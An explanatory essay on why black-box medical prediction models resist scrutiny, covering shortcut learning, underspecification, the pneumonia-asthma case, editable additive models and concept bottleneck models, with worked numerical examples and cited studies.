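# Black-box models in medicine: why they resist questioning, and how far explanations let clinicians find and correct flawed reasoning

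## What makes a medical model a black box, and why accuracy tests miss flawed reasoning

A black-box model in medicine is a prediction model that turns a patient's data into an output in a way people cannot follow, because the model is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. Risk scores that estimate a patient's chance of dying, image classifiers that detect disease in scans and language models that answer clinical questions can all be black boxes. Many of them predict well, but a model can be right about the patients in a test for reasons that would harm later patients, and people cannot directly inspect those reasons in a black box.

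Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI*, describe the knowledge-based medical systems of the 1960s and 1970s, in which programmers wrote expert knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, from the early 1970s, was the first major attempt to emulate clinical reasoning. These rules left a trace of each inference step, but they handled complicated problems poorly. Developers largely replaced them with machine learning, in which a program learns from past cases how patient data relate to outcomes. The newer models predict far better on images and language, but they leave no trace of their inference steps.

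Two kinds of user need it. An auditor, who may be a developer or a clinician, wants to know how a model behaves across all patients before a hospital adopts it. A clinician at the bedside has to decide whether to act on one prediction about one patient.

### How a model learns from labelled patients

Developers begin with records of past patients whose outcomes they know. Each record holds features and a label. A feature is one piece of information the model uses, such as age, a laboratory value or a pattern in an image. The label is the answer the model should learn to give, such as "died within 30 days".

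*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the rest of the procedure. The developers choose a family of mathematical functions that differ only in their weights, the numbers that determine how much each piece of information counts. A loss function measures how far the model's predictions fall from the true labels. The learning algorithm starts from initial weights and changes them step by step to reduce the loss. The developers then test the model on patients they kept out of training, and if it does well they usually accept it. This procedure favors models whose predictions are close to the true labels, whether or not the reasons behind those predictions are good.

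Logistic regression is the usual model for short-term outcomes, according to *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, the 2015 reporting standard known as TRIPOD. It adds up terms to get the log-odds of an outcome, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 20%, for example, means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and log-odds of about −1.4. Suppose a model starts every patient at −3.0, adds 1.1 for age over 80 and adds 0.7 for low blood pressure. A patient with neither feature has a risk of about 5%, while a patient with both has log-odds of −1.2 and a risk of about 23%. Anyone who knows the scale can see from the terms that being over 80 triples the odds and low blood pressure doubles them, regardless of the patient's other features.

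A neural network also has weights, but they can't be interpreted this way. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a threshold-like function and passes the result to the next layer, and this repeats over many layers. The effect of a single weight in a middle layer on the final risk estimate depends on the other weights and on the patient.

Developers report a model's performance with measures such as accuracy and AUC. Accuracy is the share of patients the model classifies correctly. AUC is the chance that it ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Either figure overstates the model's performance if developers compute it on the training patients. Under the TRIPOD standard, developers should therefore validate every new model internally, by checking it within the original study sample. External validation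 tests the model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, also count tests on new patients from a different period as external validation. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, call external validation important but often neglected.

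### Where the opacity comes from

Some models are black boxes only because a company owns them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term for functions that are proprietary as well as those too complicated for any human to comprehend. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American judges consult on whether a defendant is likely to be arrested again. She reports that a three-rule model based on age and the number of past crimes predicts just as accurately. A secret model may therefore be fairly simple, and its owner could end the opacity by publishing it.

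A published model can still be too large to understand. Diagnostic models often contain millions of weights, while Rudin estimates that a person can hold about seven things in mind at once. The terms also usually interact, so a reader can't take them one at a time, as they could if the model simply added them up. For example, if a raised heart rate matters only in young patients with a fever, then heart rate, age and fever can't be interpreted separately.

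Image models would be hard to interpret even if they were smaller, because the network learns its own intermediate features from pixels during training. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that a network is fully transparent as mathematics, but its parts generally have no intelligible interpretation in terms of what the network describes. A radiologist who isolated a learned feature might find that it matches no sign in any textbook. The feature may not even be visible, since neural networks can use image cues that are not obvious to humans, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work.

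Lists of what makes a model opaque vary. The sociologist Jenna Burrell names secrecy, complexity and technical illiteracy, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) repeats her list. Technical illiteracy does occur in hospitals, where a table of log-odds is opaque to a doctor who never learned the scale, but teaching can remove this source of opacity.

Opacity can also be divided by what people fail to understand, a distinction that *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) takes from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced the model's parameters. Inference opacity means that they cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. Either can occur without the other. For example, people can see how a short points score produces its prediction even if nobody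 can reconstruct why training gave age three points instead of two.

Training opacity arises because nobody can foresee what model a learning algorithm will produce, even though the algorithm itself is well understood. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine-learning course often write their own version of it. Hatherley and colleagues explain that learning algorithms are very sensitive to tiny changes in the training data, including the order in which the data arrive. Stein and Raidl add the choice of initial weights and the feedback in the optimisation, where each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced. They suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible, since a network without these properties would learn in a fundamentally different way.

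Inference opacity is the immediate obstacle for a clinician treating one patient, while training opacity is more of a problem for an auditor, who cannot assume that a retrained copy of a model she is satisfied with works in the same way. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes a related problem called update opacity, in which a model changes after deployment and users cannot tell how the new version's handling of a case differs from the old one's.

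### Why varying the inputs does not exhaust a model

One way to question a black box is to enter a patient, change one feature, and see how the predicted risk changes. This works perfectly on some models. If a model has 46 yes-or-no features, adds up its terms without interactions and returns a probability, 47 queries recover all of it. The first query enters a patient with every answer "no", and each of the other 46 switches a different feature to "yes".

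The method needs far more queries when features interact. If every pair of features can have its own joint effect, the number of queries rises to 1,082. If any combination can matter, establishing what the model does requires a query for every possible patient, and 46 yes-or-no features allow 2 to the power of 46 of them, about 70 trillion. A computer that tried a million a second would need more than two years, and somebody would still have to make sense of the answers. The method is unworkable for images, because even a picture seven pixels high and seven wide, with each pixel pure black or pure white, has more than 70 trillion variants.

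Many of the 70 trillion input combinations also describe patients who could not exist, and an alarming output for a newborn with dementia gives no reason to distrust the model on a ward. The auditor has to choose which cases to test, and she will choose the ones that occur to her. Varying the inputs is therefore a good way to confirm a suspected flaw, but it does little to rule out others.

### Two hospitals and a scanner marker

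An invented example shows how a test score can hide flawed reasoning. A hospital has chest images of 500 sick and 500 healthy patients. One of its scanners leaves a small marker in the corner of each image. Staff tend to send sicker people to that scanner, so the marker appears on 450 of the sick patients' images and 50 of the healthy patients' images.

One model uses only the marker and classifies a patient as sick whenever it is present. It is right about 450 sick patients and 450 healthy ones, so it scores 90%. Another model uses the lungs instead of the marker and is right about 90% of the patients in each group, so it also scores 90%.

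A second hospital sends patients to its scanners in order of arrival, and the marker appears on half of the scans in each group. The marker model now correctly classifies 250 of 500 sick patients and 250 of 500 healthy ones, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. The lung model stays at 90%, provided the disease looks the same at both hospitals.

Nobody could have learned this from the scores at the first hospital. Suppose its developers set aside 200 patients at random for testing, 100 sick and 100 healthy. About 90 of the sick and 10 of the healthy carry the marker, because the test patients come from the same hospital, and each model scores about 180 out of 200. Testing ten times as many patients would only make the 90% estimate more precise. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with a small network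 trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures laid out the same way, but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position.

Someone who already suspects the marker can find evidence of the flaw in the first hospital's data. One hundred patients go against the pattern, 50 healthy with the marker and 50 sick without it. The marker model gets all of them wrong, while the lung model gets about 90 right if its errors are unrelated to the marker. An overall score hides this difference because it averages these patients with all the others. An auditor can also build a test set in which the suspect feature no longer predicts anything. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*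 (2025) does this by spreading artificial shortcuts equally across the classes. All such checks start from a guess about what might be wrong. Trust in external validation also rests on a guess, though less obviously, that the new hospital differs in whatever feature the model wrongly relies on. The second hospital exposes the marker model only because its scanning practices happen to differ.

Real training would probably produce neither of these pure models. If the marker and the lungs each predict the label and their errors are independent, the algorithm lowers its loss by using both. At the first hospital the odds of sickness given the marker are 9 to 1, so the marker adds 2.2 to the log-odds when present and subtracts 2.2 when absent. The lung reading contributes the same amounts. The table shows the results of adding the two contributions, with ties broken at random.

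| Model | First hospital: accuracy, AUC | Second hospital: accuracy, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 90%, 0.90 | 50%, 0.50 |
| Lungs only | 90%, 0.90 | 90%, 0.90 |
| Both | 90%, 0.97 | 70%, 0.80 |

A developer who picked the model with the best AUC at the first hospital would pick the one that uses the marker, but that model would perform worse than the lung model wherever the marker doesn't help predict the diagnosis.

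### Equal scores from unequal models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two problems that the marker example conflates. In a structural failure, the data favour a bad feature, as they favour the model in the bottom row of the table. In underspecification, many models score equally well, though only some rely on sound features, and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. Better data on the same patients may not reveal this second problem.

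To test for this, the researchers trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values of the last training stage. They compared the versions on 3,712 standard test images and on 287 images from a type of camera absent from training. The AUCs varied more on the new camera, and sampling noise does not easily explain the difference (one-sided p = 0.007). For two of the versions, estimated risk related to actual disease rates in almost the same way on the four familiar cameras, but in quite different ways on the new one. A parallel experiment on skin photographs gave weaker results. Variation looked systematic for only one skin type, and the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

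The kidney injury experiment bears more directly on the reasons behind a model's predictions. Its model uses the hospital records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict the condition up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from blood tests, and the timing of those tests is itself informative because staff order extra ones for patients who worry them. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model, which scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on ordinary test patients, on a measure that runs to 100. They then shifted the recorded time of day and deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell by different amounts in different versions. These changes also flipped some decisions, and for two versions that differed only in their random seed, most of the flips concerned different patients or different moments.

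The paper acknowledges that some sensitivity to time of day is legitimate, since kidney function varies over the day. The disagreement between the versions is harder to justify, because it means that the ordinary test score did not determine how much a version relied on the laboratory's timetable. In a preliminary run, the model predicted just as well on the usual test with the time stamps removed, which suggests that they were unnecessary.

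### Shortcuts, and patterns that treatment creates

The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid medical link to the disease. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines shortcut learning in nearly the same terms and lists scanner artefacts, imaging protocols and hospital workflows among its sources. Real image models have learned such features, including surgeons' ink marks around suspicious moles. Newer and larger models still learn shortcuts. Pretrained image encoders need fewer examples and perform better overall, but according to *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) they do not solve the problem.

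A researcher may be able to identify the hospital or scanner from a network's internal numbers, but *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that this does not show that the network's predictions depend on that information. To show that, someone has to change the suspected cue, keep the clinical content fixed and check whether the output changes.

Treatment can create a different kind of misleading pattern. Suppose doctors know that a certain condition makes an infection dangerous, so they admit patients with that condition at once and treat them aggressively, and fewer of them die. A model trained on the records will learn that the condition lowers the risk of death. Quinn and colleagues give this account of a triage model that rated asthmatics with lung infections as low-risk. The pattern is true, because the condition does affect the outcome through the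 doctors' response to it.

A shortcut fails at a hospital where the accidental link is missing, so testing the model at a well-chosen second hospital can expose it. But a pattern that treatment created will hold at every hospital that treats these patients the same way, so the model will score well in external validation there. The harm begins when staff act on the prediction and send "low-risk" patients home, withdrawing the care that made them low-risk. Records of past patients contain no sign of this harm because staff weren't yet following the model. To foresee it, someone has to know both that the model counts the condition as protective and why the patients did well.

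### Three answers

A readable model supplies the first half of that knowledge. It is simple enough that a person can inspect every part that affects a prediction, as with the logistic regression above. Rudin adds that no single definition of a readable model fits every field, and that such models range from fully transparent ones to ones with light constraints, such as a rule that risk must never fall as some variable rises.

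A post hoc explanation describes a black box's behaviour. A separate method produces it after the model has been trained, often from the model's inputs and outputs. It may cover the whole model or a single prediction. The best-known form in imaging is the saliency map, a heat map laid over the image to show which regions most influenced the output.

Unlike a readable model, a post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model it describes. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reports what the model actually computes, whether or not it sounds plausible. In the two-hospital example, the marker model and the lung model give the same answer for about 82% of the first hospital's patients, again assuming independent errors. A method that looked only at outputs could therefore produce the explanation that the marker model reads the lungs. This would fit the model's answers for those patients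 but be entirely wrong about how it computes them, and a radiologist would find it reassuring. A readable model can't be misdescribed in this way because it is its own explanation, though its reader can still misjudge what a pattern means.

Rudin concludes that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. Hatherley and colleagues would keep the black boxes and explain them after training, because even an approximate explanation can help clinicians anticipate a model's outputs and overrule its mistakes. The philosopher Alex John London would judge a model by evidence of how well it works, as doctors judge a drug whose mechanism nobody fully understands. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises his argument.

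## The case for models that clinicians can read and edit

The asthma pattern comes from a real project of the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers found it and why they gave up their most accurate model. Caruana, who had worked on the project, went back to its patient records twenty years later with a model that was both accurate and readable.

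### The pneumonia project

The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Home treatment would save money and keep low-risk patients out of hospitals, which are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Neural networks were the strongest candidate for the clinical trial the researchers hoped to run. On one set of patients, the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On another set, the gap was about 0.02.

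The project also tried a method that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules. One rule assigned a lower risk of dying to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. In the records, these patients did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because hospitals usually admitted them straight to intensive care and the treatment was very effective. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher than average.

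Nobody had seen the asthma pattern in the neural network, but the researchers assumed it was there because the network had learned from the same records. They could retrain the network without any asthmatics, remove the asthma feature, or relabel the asthmatics in the training data as if they had died, though relabeling would confuse intensive treatment with death. The asthma problem was therefore solvable, but the researchers rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment and done well, and a network that had learned this would recommend sending them home. Reading the rules couldn't show whether the network had learned such a pattern, because a more accurate model may have learned patterns that the rules missed.

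The team chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight that anyone could set to zero or make positive. The choice was a precaution, and Caruana and colleagues do not report anyone finding a second dangerous pattern in the network. The loss of accuracy was clearer. On the first set of patients, logistic regression ranked about nine more pairs of patients in every hundred in the wrong order than the network did.

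### A model made of graphs

Logistic regression gives each feature one weight, so every extra year of age adds the same amount to the log-odds unless someone divides age into bands beforehand. A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces the weight with a curve that can bend. Caruana and colleagues used an extension, the GA2M, in which some pairs of features can also have a joint effect:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

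Here y is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who survived, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death. The function g converts that probability to log-odds. The baseline β₀ is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a coloured grid for a pair of features. To work out a patient's risk, a reader takes one number from each graph, adds these numbers to the baseline and converts the total back into a probability.

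The fitting procedure starts with the single-feature curves, then ranks every pair of features by how well it accounts for the remaining errors and adds the best pairs. Cross-validation, which repeatedly tests the model on training patients held back from fitting, determines how many pairs to keep. Each curve is a sum of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers repeated the whole fit on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results, which reduces overfitting and gives each curve error bars. They also shifted every curve to average zero over the training patients, so removing a curve does not raise or lower the predictions overall.

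The pneumonia records cover 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died, and list 46 features for each. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. The finished GA2M had 56 terms, one for each feature and one for each of ten pairs of features, out of 1,035 possible pairs. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The comparison omits the neural network from the 1990s, but a lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put its AUC at about 0.86, the same as the GA2M's. Much of the GA2M's gain over logistic regression seems to come from its curves. The logistic regression used categories drawn up by medical experts, such as age bands, and a GA2M restricted to the same categories had an AUC about 0.01 lower.

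The asthma graph again showed a lower risk of death. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns nobody had flagged in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, may die less often because they get care earlier and more aggressively. They would investigate first and then remove or redraw both terms.

Other graphs revealed oddities in the records. Staff had entered 0 for many measurements that they hadn't taken or had assumed to be normal. Most patients have a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, and the model gives them a lower risk, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. For heart rate, 91% of patients have a 0, and none has a recorded value between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly every healthy adult. The curve still covers that range without data from any patient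 in it, so a hospital that entered a true heart rate of 80 would get an arbitrary contribution to the risk score. Testing could not reveal this flaw because the test patients' records follow the same convention.

A graph shows what the model computes but not why the records contain those patterns. Risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86, for example. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. The second might come from doctors treating the very old differently, or it might be an artifact of how the model was fitted. Caruana and colleagues assume that other accurate models contain similar jumps that nobody has noticed.

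### Changing one term

This example uses invented numbers. A patient has asthma, and the baseline and all her terms except the one for asthma add up to log-odds of −2.0. The hospital admits anyone whose predicted risk is 10% or more.

| Asthma term | Total log-odds | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4, as learned | −2.4 | 8.3% | Sent home |
| 0, term removed | −2.0 | 11.9% | Admitted |
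| +0.4, term redrawn | −1.6 | 16.8% | Admitted |

With the learned term, the hospital sends home every asthmatic whose risk, based on the other terms, is between 10% and 14.2%. Removing the term puts them all back above the threshold. If the term is instead raised to +0.4, the hospital also admits asthmatics whose risk, based on the other terms, is between 6.9% and 10%.

The records can't supply the right value for the new term because they contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care, and withholding care to collect such cases would be unethical. Whoever redraws the term has to choose its value from medical knowledge. Setting it to zero is also a choice, and zero is probably too low because untreated pneumonia is so dangerous for asthmatics.

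Because the asthmatics in the test records received intensive care and mostly survived, the edited model will also tend to score slightly worse on past patients, and an auditor who judged the edit by AUC would undo it.

### Why deleting the column can fail

Removing a term from a finished model is different from deleting the asthma column before training. Caruana and colleagues warn that if developers remove a feature and retrain, the graphs of correlated features change. The remaining features can take over the pattern the developers wanted to remove.

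In another invented example, 2,000 pneumonia patients differ only in whether they have asthma and whether they wheeze. Of the 200 asthmatics, 150 wheeze, and so do 150 of the 1,800 others. Because the asthmatics receive intensive care, only 6% of them die, compared with 12% of the others. Wheezing makes no difference to the risk. With the asthma column deleted, the data contain 300 wheezing patients, of whom 27 (9%) died, and 1,700 other patients, of whom 201 (11.8%) died. A model trained on these data therefore predicts a lower risk for patients who wheeze. If the hospital sends home patients whose predicted risk is below 10%, it sends home all 300 who wheeze. They include 150 of the 200 asthmatics the deletion was supposed to protect, and 150 people without asthma whose real risk is 12%.

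If the developers keep the column during training, the asthma term accounts for the whole difference and the wheezing term stays at zero. They can then remove the asthma term, which puts all 2,000 patients above the threshold. Real columns rarely separate this neatly, since asthma overlaps with chronic lung disease and a fitted model may divide one pattern between the two. An editor therefore has to check the related graphs as well.

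### Physicians as editors

Editing a term by hand used to require writing code, but the person who knows that asthma is dangerous is usually a physician. Wang, Kale and colleagues therefore built GAM Changer (*Interpretability, Then What?*, 2022), a program that displays an additive model's graphs in a web browser and lets users redraw them. Users can select part of a curve and flatten it, replace it with a straight line, make it rise or fall steadily, or set it to zero.

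A physician on the team had trained a model on the records of 26,564 children to predict who should be treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUC was 0.865. The model's temperature curve was rightly high at both ends, because fever and abnormally low temperature are both signs of severe sepsis. But it also had a peak at 96°F with no physiological explanation, a dip between 103 and 104°F, and smaller dips above that. The model's label was whether a child had received sepsis treatment, and the team suspected that the larger dip came from doctors who first waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician removed the peak, flattened the larger dip and made the curve rise steadily through the smaller ones, because a child whose temperature fell into a dip might otherwise miss treatment.

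The physician edited the breathing-rate curve more cautiously. A straight line would have removed its fluctuations, but also a plateau at moderately raised rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who don't need sepsis treatment. The physician instead used the tool that keeps a curve from falling while changing it as little as possible, which preserved the plateau.

Some edits depend on values as much as on medical facts. Predicted risk fell at the lowest blood pressures, where records were sparse and most readings were probably errors. The physician raised the prediction there anyway, because a false alarm is safer than a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues note that for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms are the greater danger, they might adjust a model in the opposite direction.

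The team also edited a model trained on the 1990s pneumonia records. This time a machine-learning researcher made the changes after discussing them with a physician. The team set the asthma term to zero, which they called conservative because one could argue for a positive value. They also found that predicted risk fell sharply after age 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. Physicians feared that the model would deprive very old people of care, so the team raised the curve to match slightly younger patients. On a sample of 5,000 training patients, overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, and the model wrongly classified two more of the 28 patients affected.

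GAM Changer has several safeguards against bad edits. After every change, it recalculates performance for all patients, those affected by the change or a chosen subgroup. It also lists the features on which the affected patients differ most from the rest, which is how the team noticed that the edit for centenarians mainly affected women. Users can reverse any edit and record why they made it, and they must review all their edits before saving the model.

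Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a user can still fit the model too closely to the data, introduce bias or deliberately manipulate predictions. Seven data scientists who tried the program on a loan model disagreed about what to change. Five thought it made sense that applicants with almost no debt got a low score. Two of the five raised the score anyway, while another wouldn't change it without asking finance experts. The team planned to follow the edited sepsis model in a large hospital, but the 2022 paper measures edits only on past records, so it can't show whether the edits helped any patients.

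### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

This kind of editing works because the graphs are the model. With a black box, the user gets a separate explanation, which Rudin argues must be wrong for some inputs. If it matched the black box on every input, the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of patients is wrong about the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which patients those are has reason to distrust both the explanation and the model.

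An explanation can also match a model's outputs while using different features from the model, as in the two-hospital example. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data she has studied, so an explanation that used race could match the predictions fairly well and wrongly suggest that the model uses race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, the arrest-prediction program. In the wheezing example, too, one feature stands in for the one that matters.

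She also has practical objections. People often have information that isn't in the model, and they need to see whether it has already been counted. COMPAS, for instance, does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't realise this. A doctor who knows that a patient has nobody at home to look after him has the same problem with a black-box risk score, but could see in a readable model that no term covers it. When something goes wrong with a black box and its explanation, there are also two models to troubleshoot.

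Another of her objections, that data-entry errors are likely, applies to long models in general. COMPAS requires more than 130 entries. If staff mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. At the same error rate, so will about 37% of forms for the pneumonia GA2M, which needs 46 entries. Only a short score, such as one with five entries, reduces the figure to about 5%.

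Rudin argues that black boxes persist partly for financial reasons. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret model, and it doesn't bear the consequences when a prediction harms someone. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

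She admits that readable models take more work. Developers need experts in the field to decide what counts as readable, and many organisations have no analysts with the right training. The computation is also harder. One approach searches for the model that minimises the share of training patients misclassified plus λ times the model's size. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the classifications. Finding the best model this way can be extremely slow without specialised algorithms. Physicians who build models by hand also struggle. One of her collaborators spent months adding, dropping and rounding variables before an algorithm helped him finish his score.

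Rudin's case depends heavily on the claim that readable models rarely lose accuracy. She expects this because a finite dataset often allows many different models to predict about equally well. If this collection of models, which she calls the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably includes one that people can read. D'Amour and colleagues saw a danger in having so many equally good models, but for Rudin it means that developers can look for a readable one among them. She presents this as a theory, though, and it doesn't guarantee a readable model for any particular dataset.

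### What readability costs on tabular data

Rudin limits her strongest claim about accuracy to structured data with meaningful features, such as age and laboratory results. She reports that in her work on electrical failures in New York, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team improved performance much more by reading the results, correcting the data and training again. Comparisons on fixed datasets would not show this advantage. The zeros in the pneumonia records are the sort of data problem she means.

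In their second case study, Caruana and colleagues predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They trained on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested on 100,823 from 2013. The GA2M reached an AUC of 0.7833, practically the same as the 0.7835 of LogitBoost, an accurate method that combines many trees. Logistic regression reached 0.7523. Using a model that clinicians can read as curves therefore had almost no effect on AUC, but using the simpler form, with one weight per feature, lowered it by about 0.03.

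The readmission model is also hard to read in full, because it has 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed the six terms that contributed most to the risk of each of three patients, rather than going through every term. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top contributions came from a long history of hospital stays. Such a list helps a clinician at the bedside, because usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. Ruling out another asthma pattern is harder. An auditor can rank the terms by importance and work down the list, but a dangerous term that affects only a small group of patients could be far down it.

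More recent tests on general datasets suggest that a small accuracy gap between readable models and black boxes sometimes remains. In *XNNTab* (2025), a readable neural network for tabular data matched XGBoost, a widely used black box made of many decision trees, on two datasets and was slightly behind on four. The network beat the other readable models on nearly all of them, so developers who choose an older readable method may give up more accuracy. In *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (2025), XGBoost ranked first across 15 datasets and a readable network of logical rules came third. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model developed at Microsoft, as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost and random forests, though this comparison comes from earlier work.

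These results support a qualified version of Rudin's claim. On tabular data, the best readable models come close to the best black boxes, and on Caruana and colleagues' two medical tasks they matched or beat the tree-based black boxes. Where such a readable model exists, London's argument that accuracy should come first therefore gives little reason to prefer a black box. But the accurate readable models are too long for a doctor to memorise, and results on general datasets are only indirect evidence of how models perform on hospital records.

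### Images: predicting the findings first

An additive model over pixels would be useless to a radiologist, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that readability is much harder to define for images. She proposes a network that compares parts of a new image with typical parts of training images and adds up the similarities. In tests on pictures of birds, it might match a bird's head with a typical sparrow's head. She reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues derived them from.

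Concept bottleneck models use terms that clinicians already know. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the idea on 36,369 knee X-rays from a study of osteoarthritis. From each X-ray, the first stage of the model predicts ten findings that radiologists use, called concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second stage uses only those ten predicted values to predict how severe the disease is. A radiologist can read the values and check them against the image. A heat map gives her less information to check. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* notes that a map highlighting the edge of a lung nodule does not show whether the model responded to its spikes, its lobes or its texture.

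Koh and colleagues trained the two stages in three ways. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the first stage's predictions. In joint training, both stages learn together, and a weight determines how much the concepts count relative to the final answer. They also trained a standard network without concepts, and a multitask network that predicts the concepts but doesn't have to use them for the answer. The table gives the errors for knees, as the root-mean-square error on a grade from 0 to 3, and for photographs of 200 bird species.

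| Model | Knee grade error | Bird species error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 16.2% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The best bottlenecks were about as accurate as the multitask network, which is the fairest comparison because it also had the concept labels. On the bird task, every bottleneck lost accuracy. The results probably differ because radiologists grade knee arthritis from the same findings the bottleneck uses, so little relevant information lies outside them. It would be harder to preserve accuracy for a disease that doctors recognise without being able to list its signs.

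Someone also has to label the concepts in the training images. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* calls this a substantial burden, and *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* calls it a key challenge in diagnosing skin lesions. The labels can partly offset this work by reducing the number of training images needed. The sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the knee images did as well as the standard network trained on all of them.

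The bottleneck can also reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared against the same kind of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. Species share concepts such as wing colour, so no single background goes with a concept. This protection depends on the choice of concepts. If a scanner marker appeared mostly on knees with bone spurs, the first stage could learn to detect spurs from the marker.

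### Correcting a concept

The bottleneck lets a clinician correct the model while using it. If the model reports a bone spur that the radiologist can see is only an artefact of the image, she can change that value, and the second stage recalculates the severity from the corrected list. Koh and colleagues found that replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values reduced the error on the knees from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from labels in the dataset, so the experiment shows how the model responds to correct information, but not whether a working radiologist would notice the mistakes and fix them.

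Correction can backfire when the predicted values contain information beyond the concepts they name, a problem known as concept leakage. Suppose the first stage scores a bone spur at 0.95 on images with a scanner marker and 0.85 on images without one. A radiologist would read both scores as "spur present", and every test would count the concept as correct. But the second stage receives the exact score and can use the difference to detect the marker, so the model can still rely on this shortcut even though it doesn't appear in the list of findings.

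*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this case, task leakage, as a predicted concept revealing more about the final label than the true concept does, as measured by mutual information. A predicted concept can also carry extra information about a different concept, which the paper calls inter-concept leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" to help it predict "male". Leakage doesn't lower measured performance, so ordinary tests rarely reveal it.

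One way to measure leakage is to check whether a model is more accurate than its concepts should allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares a model's accuracy with that of the best possible prediction from the true concepts. If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and the model reaches 86%, the other six points must come from other information. The comparison only works if researchers know the upper limit, which is rarely obvious for real diseases.

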